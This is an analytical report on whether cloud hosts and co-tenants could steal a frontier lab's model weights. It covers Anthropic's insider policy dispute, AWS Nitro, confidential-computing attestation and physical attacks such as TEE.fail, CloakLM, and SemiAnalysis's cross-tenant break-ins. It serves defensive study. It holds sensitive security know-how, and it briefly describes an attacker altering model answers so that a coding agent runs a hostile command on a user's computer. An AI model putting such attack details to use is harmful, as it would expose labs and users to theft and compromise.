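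Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. On 14 May 2025 it changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The footnote counted insiders as sophisticated if they had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access to them.

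According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's main worry about chemical, biological and similar weapons was that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It also thought that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

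Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the May change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He counted anyone with authorised access as an insider, regardless of employer, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He thought this was a natural category because people with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons in any company, and each company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. At that level of AI capability, he was mostly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups, and he thought the threat called for security that stops most opportunistic attackers.

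Habryka thought that "insiders" could only mean Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors. He estimated that the exception would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people on the broader reading, whereas he and others who had read the policy would have guessed 50 to 100. Both figures are his rough guesses. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and he expected Anthropic's own people to outnumber the outsiders in the category.

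The text supports Habryka's reading more than Karnofsky's, though not conclusively. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and the changelog also refers to "employees". A separate clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. That clause would have been much less useful if the partner's own people were exempt. In Karnofsky's favour, the footnote defines insiders by the systems they can access and doesn't mention their employer. Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would side with him.

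Later in the exchange, Karnofsky explained that he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people authorised to access the weights themselves, and was not sure why the footnote referred to systems instead. On that reading, Anthropic had promised to stop a data centre technician who has physical access to the machine but no authorisation to access the weights. Karnofsky agreed that the promise covered such people. He believed that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

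An executive at a cloud provider who had no authorisation would presumably be within the policy's scope too, so the dispute comes back to Habryka's third and fourth steps. Those steps are about what the machines and buildings allow, which can't be settled by interpreting the policy.

### What happened to the wording

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise this point, and that the episode had made him doubt the policy should include so much specific detail. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy, removing the disputed wording along with the rest of the ASL-3 security standard.

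At the start of December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, as current. This version doesn't list which attackers are in and out of scope, and it has no clause about partners' environments and no rule for cloud hosts. The closest it comes to a rule for hosts is requiring the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. Anthropic now commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections but warns that the specifics may change.

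The new policy also recommends measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. For AI that can do the work of a lab's entire research staff, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress, Anthropic recommends that even insiders with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. It gives employees and contractors, including the lab's chief executive, as examples of these insiders, but does not mention a host's staff.

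According to these recommendations, developers under a credible safety regime for the whole industry "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Anthropic and Google, its host and competitor, were both under such a regime, Anthropic could on this view exclude Google's executives from the attackers it must defend against. Until then, the recommendation is to defend against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by such a regime, and a competitor that owns the data center is surely a candidate.

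Habryka could not make the same accusation today, because Anthropic no longer makes the promise he accused it of breaking. The company now describes its protections in regular risk reports. It may redact these to protect sensitive details or to meet contractual obligations to third parties, and either reason could easily apply to arrangements with a cloud provider. Since July it has had to acknowledge each redaction, at least in general terms.

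### How much does AWS's design prevent?

Some of Habryka's critics thought he had confused being near a machine with being able to read what is on it. Their main example was AWS's Nitro System, which combines special hardware with a minimal hypervisor. AWS introduced it in 2017 and now runs all its modern virtual machines on it.

AWS states that nobody can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or see customer data on its encrypted storage. Staff maintain servers through a limited set of administrative commands, which AWS logs and audits and which give no access to customer data. AWS says these restrictions are part of the system's design, so even its most privileged operators cannot bypass them. If this is right, the design removes administrator access to the host altogether, which is much better than forbidding staff to use it.

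AWS paid NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine the design. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes an architecture review focused on AWS's claims about the security of Nitro's administrative interfaces. NCC began the review in the last quarter of 2022 and published its report in May 2023. It found no gaps, "as a matter of design", that would undermine the claims. AWS claims, among other things, that its employees cannot log in to the host, that no administrative interface can reach customer content there, and that employees cannot read custom
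content in encrypted storage.

NCC's review is good evidence that the designers did not leave themselves a way in, since reviewers of an architecture can find one and NCC found none. But it does not establish that every server matches the design. The claims about logins, interfaces and storage also don't cover someone who opens a server and attaches equipment to it. That person would not be using any mechanism that AWS provides, so the theft could succeed even if all three claims were true. None of the claims refers to AI chips, whose own memory holds most of the weights while a model runs. The chips that labs rent from AWS today are also newer than the review.

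NCC has also examined AWS's managed Kubernetes service. The service matters because whoever controls job scheduling may be able to start software next to the weights. AWS claims that its staff can put software on the service's control plane only through a trusted release process, and that customers who turn on audit logs can see anything AWS staff do through the cluster's main interface. A customer that keeps those logs has some chance of noticing an intruder from the provider's side.

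In reply to the Nitro argument, Habryka said that hardware has a long history of known weaknesses to people with unlimited time alone with it. Based on his reading and conversations with people in the field, he thought a mildly sophisticated team could get unencrypted weights from a typical server rack running Claude. Nobody in the exchange demonstrated such an attack on the machines Anthropic uses, or showed that those machines would withstand one. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator during processing, is an attempt to prevent such attacks. Habryka took an Anthropic paper on the technique as a sign that most data centres did not yet have what the paper called for.

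Nitro also gives less protection against AWS as a whole than against any one of its operators. AWS employees write, approve and release the software that keeps AWS employees out, so an executive with authority over enough of them could in principle order a version with a backdoor. This would involve engineers and reviewers, not just one technician in a server hall, and would leave records in several places. The design therefore can't rule out a theft that the company has decided on, but it greatly increases the number of people who would have to take part.

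When a lab rents a virtual machine, Nitro protects the lab's data from the host's operators. But on Bedrock, Amazon's managed service for selling access to models, Amazon also runs the software inside the virtual machine, so the model needs protection from the people who run that service too. AWS has published a similar no-access design for this purpose, called Mantle.

All this evidence is about AWS. Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and the neoclouds have different hardware and procedures, so a good review of Nitro is no evidence about any of them, though Habryka's critics treated AWS as a stand-in for any competently run cloud. Neoclouds that rent out bare metal rely on entirely different controls, and a thief can target whichever host has the weakest security.

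A single AWS administrator probably could not copy a model using the ordinary tools of the job. A technician acting alone would need skill, equipment and unsupervised time, and it is not publicly known whether those would be enough on current AI servers. A provider acting on its executives' orders probably could copy a model, unless the lab has hardware protection that the provider can't bypass.

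### Would a provider dare?

Cloud providers may still have good reasons not to copy a lab's model, even when they are able to. Unlike a technical barrier, these reasons only deter a thief who expects to be caught and cares about the consequences.

In the United States, stealing a trade secret for commercial gain is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and the owner can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. An executive who ordered the theft of a model would personally risk prison for the company's benefit.

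The commercial penalties could be even larger. Banks, governments and competitors store secrets on the same clouds, and a provider caught reading one customer's data would have trouble keeping the others. It would also risk losing the victim's business. Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars with Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, and would presumably try to leave a provider that stole its model. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so stealing the model would damage Amazon's own investment.

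Karnofsky doubted that these companies had executive-approved teams for stealing from partners, and thought executives were unlikely to approve such theft until AI was far more capable. Habryka also thought it unlikely, but not absurd. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had an espionage team able to steal a model's weights, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider trying to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk within a year. These are one person's estimates, with no data or model behind them. The year has since passed, but even a complete absence of known cases would be little evidence of whether he was right, because copying leaves the original in place and a careful thief would not disclose the theft.

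He also described a situation in which theft would be profitable. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Anthropic's weights raises the chance of having it by ten percentage points, and the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected gain is then 0.30 × 0.10, or 3% of the company's value. The expected loss is 10% of whatever the company would lose if caught, so it exceeds the gain only if getting caught would wipe out more than 30% of the company's value.

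The result depends heavily on the chance of being caught, and 10% seems low for a plan that needs many people. If ten employees have to know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The theft would then be profitable only if getting caught cost the company less than about 7.5% of its value. The 5% is invented for illustration, but the chance of being caught rises with the number of people who know, so a design like Nitro, which forces a thief to recruit more colleagues, also strengthens the deterrent.

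A competitor may also gain less from stealing a model than Habryka supposed. It could study the model in secret, but it could hardly sell it to the public without somebody noticing. Google already has frontier models of its own, and any competitor can learn a fair amount about Claude by paying to use it.

But companies with a great deal to lose have still committed large, deliberate frauds. Habryka's example was Volkswagen, which rigged the emissions tests of its diesel cars. The incentives may also change. If a lead of a few months in AI decides which companies survive, the estimated 3% gain would be far too low. Not all hosts are as big and diversified as Microsoft, either. Since the dispute, Anthropic has started running Claude at SpaceX, which owns a competing lab, under agreements that either side can end at short notice.

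These deterrents work best against a decision by the company, because executives have time to consider the risk of prison and a fall in the share price. They are much less effective against a technician paid by someone else, who may expect to be gone before anyone finds out and has no reason to care what happens to the employer. The lab depends almost entirely on the technical barriers, and on the provider enforcing its own rules, to stop that person.

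## Can hardware encryption hide a model from the company that hosts it?

A lab can encrypt its model's weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them into memory to run the model. The host's administrators can access the decrypted weights there for as long as the model is in service.

Homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it, could in principle hide a model from its host. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times, which rules it out for language models. The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which the processor sets up a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE) and decrypts the weights only for software inside it. The host's operating system and hypervisor can't read the data inside, so the lab no longer has to trust the people who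 administer them. It still has to trust other parties, which vary from step to step.

### Releasing a model to a rented server

Suppose a lab wants to serve a model from a cloud provider's server. It has put the encrypted weights in the provider's storage and kept the decryption key on a key server of its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a way to release the key, which works roughly like this:

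1. Hardware identity: the chip maker gives each processor a secret key and certifies it, so a signature made with that key shows that a message came from a genuine chip. The lab has to trust the manufacturer to build the chip correctly and to protect the keys.
2. Measured start-up: as the server boots, the hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each piece of software it loads. Changing a single character of the software changes the hash. A hash identifies the software but can't tell anyone whether it is safe, so the lab has to trust whoever wrote and built it.
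3. Attestation: the program in the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware then signs a statement that contains the hashes and the public key. The lab has to trust that nobody has extracted the chip's signing key, because a thief could use it to sign false statements.
4. Key release: the lab's key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved ones. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. The host passes the message along but can't open it, since the private key never leaves the TEE. The lab has to trust everyone who can edit the approved list.
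5. Protected execution: the program decrypts the weights and sends them over an encrypted link to the GPU, which has a protected area of its own. The hardware turns off debugging tools that could reveal them. The lab has to trust the designs of both chips, which usually come from different companies, and the people who can physically reach them.
6. Encrypted output: the program encrypts its answers before they leave the TEE. If the user's device does the decrypting, the host can't read the conversation. If the provider's own software decrypts the traffic first, the arrangement protects the weights but not the conversation. Either way, the lab has to trust the program to send out answers and nothing else.

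Suppose an engineer at the provider changes the program so that it also writes the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk. The altered program has a different hash, which the hardware includes in the statement it signs. Because that hash doesn't match the approved one, the key server doesn't send the key, and the provider can't decrypt the weights. If the engineer edited the statement to show the approved hash, the signature would be invalid. Altering the approved program after it starts shouldn't work either, because the TEE keeps the host from changing the program's memory.

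A legitimate update by the lab also changes the hash, so the lab has to approve each new version before it can run, then remove the old one from the approved list. If the lab forgets to remove it, and the old version has a known flaw, the provider can start that version, receive the key and use the flaw to access the weights.

### The design from Anthropic and Pattern Labs

The paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, also covers what can go wrong before the server starts.

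The program that loads the model handles the lab's weights and the users' data on the provider's machine, so the lab, the users and the provider all have a reason to worry about who wrote it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the lab and provider at least share the source code, and preferably publish it. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Each party can then build the program independently and compare results. Publishing the source reveals no weights or secrets, because the program is a generic loader that contains none.

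The location of the key server matters just as much. The most convenient option is a cloud provider's key service, which can check attestations automatically. But a provider that runs the key service has both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them, so encryption doesn't hide the model from it. An intruder who takes over the lab's administrator account could also change the service's rules and decrypt the weights. A lab can avoid both problems by running a key server on its own machine, but it then has to build and defend that server. According to the paper, the two highest of RAND's five security levels require the lab to keep the key inside a TEE. For especially risky models, the lab might also keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

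The paper describes a design for serving models and doesn't cover training or the links between AI chips. When Anthropic announced the paper in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, it said it was "researching and building" this technology, so the paper is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than of how it protected Claude at the time. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027.

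### What the hardware supports

AWS, Azure and Google all offer confidential computing on ordinary processors. Azure and Google offer confidential virtual machines, and AWS offers Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments based on its Nitro System. Nitro blocks access by AWS's operators, but AWS designs Nitro, so the host is certifying its own hardware. On machines with Intel or AMD processors, the chipmaker certifies the chip instead of the host.

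Cloud customers have much less choice for AI chips. In September 2025, Chrapek and colleagues found that only Azure and Google offered confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 in full production. No cloud provider yet offered it on the newer B100.

Nvidia has extended the protection with each generation of chips. On Hopper, the H100's generation, each confidential virtual machine normally gets one GPU. Another Hopper mode protects eight GPUs together but leaves the links between them unencrypted to save time. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could read the data on those links, though the equipment to do so may be hard to get.

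Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the links between GPUs. Rubin is the third generation to support confidential computing, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes Rubin's 72-GPU rack as the largest protected unit available. Nvidia also advertises "Confidential Bare Metal" to developers of frontier models. This could matter a great deal, because labs that rent from neoclouds mostly choose bare metal, while Intel's and AMD's current server protections are mainly for virtual machines.

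Published accounts disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. Chrapek and colleagues say it does, but Jain and colleagues say that Nvidia's chips only control access to this memory and store the weights there unencrypted. Neither group tested it. If Jain and colleagues are right, someone with the skill to probe the memory directly might be able to read the weights.

Labs also use chips from companies other than Nvidia. Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1's newsletter post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, written some time after November 2025. Encrypting Anthropic's copies of Claude on Nvidia hardware does not protect a copy on a TPU without confidential computing.

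### What it costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Asad and Grunseid ran each job with protection on and off, using one server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Both work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor. They measured speed but did not check whether the protection holds. The table combines their results with the H100 test by Chrapek and colleagues. A "B" after a number means billions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.

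| Work | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Serving Llama 2, 7B | One H100 on Azure | 4–8% less output |
| Serving Qwen3, 8B, with unpatched software | One B200 | 34–39% less output |
| Serving Qwen2.5, 72B, with patched software | One B200 | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% at worst |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, 229B, long answers | Eight B200s | About 3% less output |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, 229B, short answers | Eight B200s | About 14% less output |
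| Training a 43B mixture-of-experts model | Eight B200s | 11% more time |
| Training a 41B model with 16-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 13% more time |
| Training the same 41B model with 8-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 24% more time |

Hardware encryption barely slows the arithmetic; the delay comes from moving data and instructions across encrypted links. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the main processor submits work to the GPU. In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the software made about 185 submissions for each step of generating text. That adds about 2.2 milliseconds (185 × 12 microseconds) to a step that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling many instructions into one submission avoids most of this delay.

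The worst result in the table came instead from unpatched software, which made the GPU wait while the server copied back each token when protection was on. A patch removed almost all of that delay.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that software can't fully eliminate. Asad and Grunseid halved the slowdown for MiniMax-M2.7, to about 1.5%, by splitting the model over four GPUs instead of eight, while keeping 94% of the output. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (July 2026) likewise claims 98% of normal performance on Blackwell. Performance is therefore a weak reason for a lab to leave the protection off when serving long answers on recent Nvidia chips, at least if each copy of the model fits on one server.

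### Why training is harder to protect

Copies of a model that serve customers can work independently. Each server or rack attests, receives the key and answers its own requests. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one copy and constantly exchange results, so they depend much more on the links between servers.

Normally, a network card can read directly from a GPU's memory. Nvidia's protection blocks this on current systems, so data moving between GPUs on different servers has to pass through each server's main processor. Chrapek and colleagues report that this limits transfers between protected H100 servers to 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 without protection. At those rates, moving 100 gigabytes would take about 33 seconds instead of 2.5. Encrypting the network traffic as well can add up to 90% overhead.

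Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, so the 10–13% slowdown they found for ordinary 16-bit training is probably far too low for a whole cluster. Kahn put the cost of Anthropic's research computing at $9.7 billion for the first half of 2026. If all of that computing took even 11–13% longer, it would cost over $1 billion more.

Newer hardware should help. A standard called TDISP lets a GPU and a network card join the protected area directly, so data would no longer have to detour through the main processors. In June 2026, the hardware and drivers it needed were not yet available for Asad and Grunseid's system. Rubin's protected racks are also a big improvement, but a run on 7,200 GPUs would still fill 100 of them. Jain and colleagues point out that Nvidia's protection doesn't cover the network between racks, and that a single unprotected machine breaks the guarantee for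 the whole system.

Training is also awkward to protect for reasons unrelated to speed. Researchers change their code often, and every change to the measured software produces a new hash that someone has to approve. Confidential computing turns off some of the tools engineers use to diagnose slow jobs, because those tools could leak data. The lab also has to encrypt every checkpoint, and any replacement server must pass attestation before it can join the job.

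Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two ways to protect a model during training. The lab can train inside a TEE, or it can train on well-defended ordinary servers, then encrypt the finished weights and destroy the unencrypted copies. On a rented cluster, the second method would leave the weights readable on the host's machines throughout training.

Jain and colleagues consider training less exposed than serving, because the weights keep changing and stay in a few tightly managed clusters. Fewer copies do give a thief fewer places to look. But a checkpoint from the last week of training may be almost as useful as the finished model, and an unreleased model is often the one a lab most wants to protect.

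### Trusting the host as a landlord

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of confidential computing, says the customer must still trust AMD, its firmware and the cryptography. The customer must also trust the company that houses the running machine not to attack it physically. In most clouds, this company also runs the hypervisor. The customer therefore doesn't have to trust the provider as an administrator, but still has to trust it not to abuse its physical access to the machine.

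This leaves open Habryka's scenario, in which a provider's executives give a team of thieves unlimited physical access to the servers.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that such a theft may cost much less than experts had assumed. Earlier work had put the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but they did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. With physical access to a server and control of its operating system, they extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and secrets from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes Battering RAM, another 2025 attack that requires physical access and extracts secrets from protected hardware.

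Losing an attestation key is worse than losing the data on one server, because whoever holds the key can sign false statements about other machines. Chuang and colleagues used one they had obtained to pass Nvidia's attestation checks while running work on an unprotected GPU. In the example above, the lab's key server would receive a valid signature and the approved hashes, and would send the weights' key to a machine that anyone could read. The provider might need to break into only one processor, even one that had never run the lab's model.

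Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as out of scope, so neither promises that its products will stop them. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel has said it can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update, and AMD plans no firmware update either. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix was unrealistic as of 2026. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's protection depends on the main processor's, so a weakness in the processor can also affect the GPU, and they want future AI chips to protect themselves.

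*TEE Anchor* also argues that closely guarded data centres are more resistant to these attacks, because an attacker has to install equipment on the machine. This argument is good against an outside thief but much weaker against the hosting company, which employs the guards. A technician acting alone would pose a threat somewhere between the two, because someone who replaces broken parts can reach the machine but might not control its operating system, which the attack on Intel's hardware also required.

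Labs can make a forged attestation less useful by accepting attestations only from specific processors they know are in a secure building. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators of protected systems have begun doing this. A key stolen from any other machine would then fail the check, though the provider could still attack one of the approved processors.

Some attacks need no equipment on the server. Side channels are indirect clues, such as timing or patterns of memory use, that can reveal what a protected program is doing. Chip makers have fixed some of these. After researchers exploited the host software's access to encrypted memory, AMD added a feature to hide that memory, though Chuang and colleagues got around the feature with physical access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that somebody could tamper with a chip before it reaches the data centre, or copy the encrypted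 weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them. Changing the key later wouldn't protect a copy already taken.

Even so, confidential computing would make it considerably harder for the host to steal a model. If the protection works and the key server is outside the host's control, the host would have to attack the hardware or find a flaw in the approved software. That should stop most curious or bribed administrators, but probably not a provider that had decided to steal the model.

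### Scrambling the weights in software

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues built, needs no special hardware. Standard software stores a model's weights in long, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the raw contents of a GPU's memory can more easily reassemble the model. CloakLM scatters the weights around the memory and can reshuffle them while the model runs. It also adds meaningless traffic to the link between the main processor and the GPU, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

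The researchers tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes off a GPU from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. The model ran no slower in normal use, though loading it took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte.

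In a second test, Jain and colleagues used software to emulate a thief who physically listens to the link between processor and GPU. The target was a small yes-or-no classifier. CloakLM reduced the accuracy of the thief's rebuilt copy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing. This is only weak evidence that CloakLM would protect a frontier model from a real listening device.

CloakLM makes theft harder but does not keep the weights secret. They remain unencrypted in memory, and a thief who learns the scrambled order can restore them. The tests used attacks designed for unscrambled memory, and a thief who knew about CloakLM might do better. CloakLM also protects a model only while it is being served, not during training.

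For a lab worried about its host, the larger problem is that CloakLM assumes the server's operating system, hypervisor and firmware can be trusted. On a virtual machine, the provider controls all three, which run beneath the lab's own operating system, so the provider's administrators could look up where the weights are. That assumption is more realistic on bare metal, although the firmware is usually still the provider's.

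Jain and colleagues say that most models run without confidential computing, partly because it adds 10–20% to response times. The newer Blackwell measurements weaken that argument when a model runs on a single server. CloakLM may be more useful as an extra layer on protected machines or, if someone adapts it, on chips that have no hardware protection.

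## Can other customers of the same cloud reach a lab's work?

Confidential computing mainly defends against the company that runs the machines. A lab may also share servers, switches, storage or management software with that company's other customers. In 2026 a research firm showed that a customer of one neocloud could run commands inside another customer's environment. Frontier labs usually rent whole servers, and often whole clusters, so this attack would probably not have affected them. But they still depend on systems that the provider uses for all its customers, and they sometimes use hardware that another customer used before them.

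### How a cloud keeps its tenants apart

A container is a package that holds a program and the files it needs. The server runs it as an ordinary process and uses features of the operating system to limit what it can access. As Dill explains in *Container vs virtual machine*, all the containers on a server share its kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor keeps it separate from the others.

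Suppose two tenants share a server and one of them is hostile. If only containers separate them, one flaw in the kernel, or in the software that sets up the containers, can give the hostile tenant control of the whole server, including the other tenant's files and memory. If each tenant's containers run inside a separate virtual machine, the same flaw only gives the attacker control of a virtual machine it was already renting, and it needs another flaw in the hypervisor to get further. On bare metal there is no other tenant on the server, so the attacker has to come through the network, the storage or the management systems, or to have rented the same server earlier.

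Nvidia's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for companies that build clouds with its chips, rates bare metal as the best way to separate tenants but also the most expensive, partly because the provider has to clean the whole server between customers. Nvidia thinks virtual machines are good enough for most work, but recommends keeping each server to one tenant where possible.

Tenants on different servers usually share switches. On the frontend network, the provider gives each tenant its own virtual network, and the switches or network cards stop traffic from crossing between them. The backend network is harder to divide. Many AI clusters build it with InfiniBand, a technology from supercomputing. According to Oracle, InfiniBand's design assumes that one trusted organisation runs everything connected to it, but in a bare metal cloud each tenant has full administrator rights over its servers. The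 backend network also lets one server write directly into another's memory, including the memory of its AI chips, so a mistake in separating tenants there can be serious.

InfiniBand separates tenants with partitions. Every packet carries a partition number, and the switches drop packets whose number doesn't match one assigned to the port. A default partition includes every server, because the network's controller has to reach them all. A server can be a full or a limited member of a partition, and two limited members can't communicate with each other. Oracle makes its tenants' servers limited members of the default partition, so they can reach only the controller through it.

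Oracle found that partitions weren't enough, because the network recognises each server by a hardware identifier that a tenant with administrator rights can change to impersonate someone else's machine. To prevent this, Oracle records the identifiers in the factory and gives the controller a complete map of which device belongs at which port. The controller disables a port if the wrong device is connected to it. Each device also has its own management key, which changes daily.

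Oracle had to work much of this out with its hardware vendor because it found little practical public guidance. A smaller provider rushing to open a data centre may not manage to do the same. Nvidia, which makes the equipment, admits that customers underuse InfiniBand's security features because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet, the usual alternative. It warns that "even a minor configuration error" could expose proprietary data, and now offers preset profiles that turn on the protections together.

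Other shared systems also have to keep tenants apart. Storage software has to check which tenant owns each volume. Every server has a management controller, a small computer that lets the provider restart or repair the machine remotely, and tenants should have no way to reach it. Nvidia says tenants must not share a Kubernetes control plane, although control planes for different tenants can run in virtual machines on the same physical server. Most providers also offer monitoring dashboards, which should be able to fetch only the viewing tenant's data.

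### The SemiAnalysis tests

From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth while preparing a new edition of the firm's ratings. The providers supplied the clusters, and the testers worked as a customer would. On at least one cluster, they could log in as server administrators. They looked for outdated software and bad configuration, using published descriptions of flaws, some more than three years old, and ordinary AI models with their safeguards on. They neither found nor needed new vulnerabilities, so a customer without unusual skill could probably have done much the same.

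Every kind of separation failed somewhere:

| What tenants share | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Servers | Testers broke out of containers and virtual machines and gained administrator rights |
| Frontend network | Some tenants had no virtual network of their own |
| Backend network | Partitions or security keys were missing or wrong, so testers could list other tenants' machines |
| Storage | Systems did not properly enforce the rules on who could open which volume |
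| Management | Testers could reach a network of management controllers |
| Monitoring | One credential could read every tenant's data |

Nanos and colleagues mention the virtual machine escapes only in their summary; the cases they describe in detail involve containers. Much of what they saw was metadata, such as the names of other tenants' machines and how busy those machines were. It came from banks, telecoms companies, universities, unnamed AI labs and, in one case, the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the ten largest economies.

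In the most serious case, one provider put several tenants on a single Kubernetes cluster. It used vCluster, which gives each tenant what looks like a private cluster, in a mode where tenants still share the underlying servers. The testers first noticed they could see the names and hardware details of other tenants' work. They then found that the software was more than two years out of date, that the rules meant to block traffic between tenants weren't working, and that anyone on the internet could contact the program managing containers on each server.

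Nanos and colleagues identified three possible ways to take over another tenant's environment and built one in an afternoon. The provider set up a second account for them, and they used their first account to run commands in the second. They controlled both accounts, so the demonstration didn't affect anyone else's work. But one of the other tenants on that cluster was a prominent company selling access to open models. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and perhaps altered the model's answers. If a user was running a coding agent with few restrictions, an altered answer could contain a command that the agent would run on the user's computer. The provider fixed the problem after several reminders over a few months, mostly by upgrading vCluster and following vCluster's instructions.

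The testers also examined a different kind of boundary, the backend network. From a rented cluster, they could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, including the names of other customers. The provider had made a partition for them but left the default one open. They went no further, so they showed that they could identify other customers' machines, but not that they could read anything on them. This finding seems to predate the main tests. Nanos and colleagues say it came from a test in November 2025, and that the provider's marketing team asked them in April 2026 to remove or rephrase a sentence about the visible endpoints. The marketing team said engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025.

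On another cluster, the testers' four servers couldn't communicate properly with each other. They could still see 80 machines on the network, because the provider had made them full members of the default partition. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the machines and hadn't finished setting up the cluster. Test clusters may therefore be set up worse than normal ones, but a paying customer in a hurry for chips might well get an unfinished cluster too.

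The dashboard failure first appeared when a monitoring page showed the testers somebody else's machine alongside their own four servers. After reporting it, they found that the credential behind the page could read logs and measurements from every tenant, including the intelligence agency. Only the page's display kept tenants' data apart. The exposed data covered how hard each tenant's chips were working, the names of projects and the number of requests reaching some models. A competitor could use it to learn when a lab started a large run and how many chips the lab was using, though the data did not include model weights. The provider fixed the fault within a week.

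### How far to trust the results

*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) doesn't name the vulnerable providers. It describes individual cases without reporting how many of the 25 providers had each fault, so it gives no failure rate. The sample also isn't random, because SemiAnalysis tracks 323 providers, according to the report, and tested in depth 25 that gave it a cluster. Firms that volunteer may be more careful than average, although a high rating is valuable enough that weaker ones have a reason to volunteer too.

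SemiAnalysis also sells consulting and research on this market, including data on neoclouds, and an alarming report may attract subscribers. An earlier edition of the ratings, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025), said that no payment from clients depended on how the firm rated anyone. The firm still has a good deal of influence. When some providers were slow to respond or hostile, it told their customers and investors about the faults. Every provider eventually confirmed a fix or let the testers check one, so those faults should be gone, but there are very probably others.

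vCluster has a reason to dispute the central finding, but its *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) accepts the account of the cross-tenant attack, which makes it the best support for that finding. The company helped the provider move to a better design, but blames it for ignoring vCluster's documentation. A separate control plane lets each tenant choose its own settings and upgrade when it likes, but doesn't stop a container escape on a server that two tenants share. For customers who don't trust each other, vCluster recommends separate networks and its "Private Nodes" mode, in which each server belongs to one tenant.

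vCluster designed the shared mode in 2021 for departments inside a single large company. CoreWeave used it in an older service, CoreWeave Classic, then spent years building a replacement with stronger separation. The private mode only became generally available in August 2025, so a provider that built its service earlier would have had to find another solution or accept the weaker one.

vCluster sells the fix it recommends. vCluster also points out, as a selling point, that SemiAnalysis's own security criteria ask for "vCluster or similar isolation". Its advice may still be right. Nvidia's guide likewise says that each worker node, meaning a machine that runs a tenant's containers, should belong to exactly one tenant.

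### One shared component, many providers

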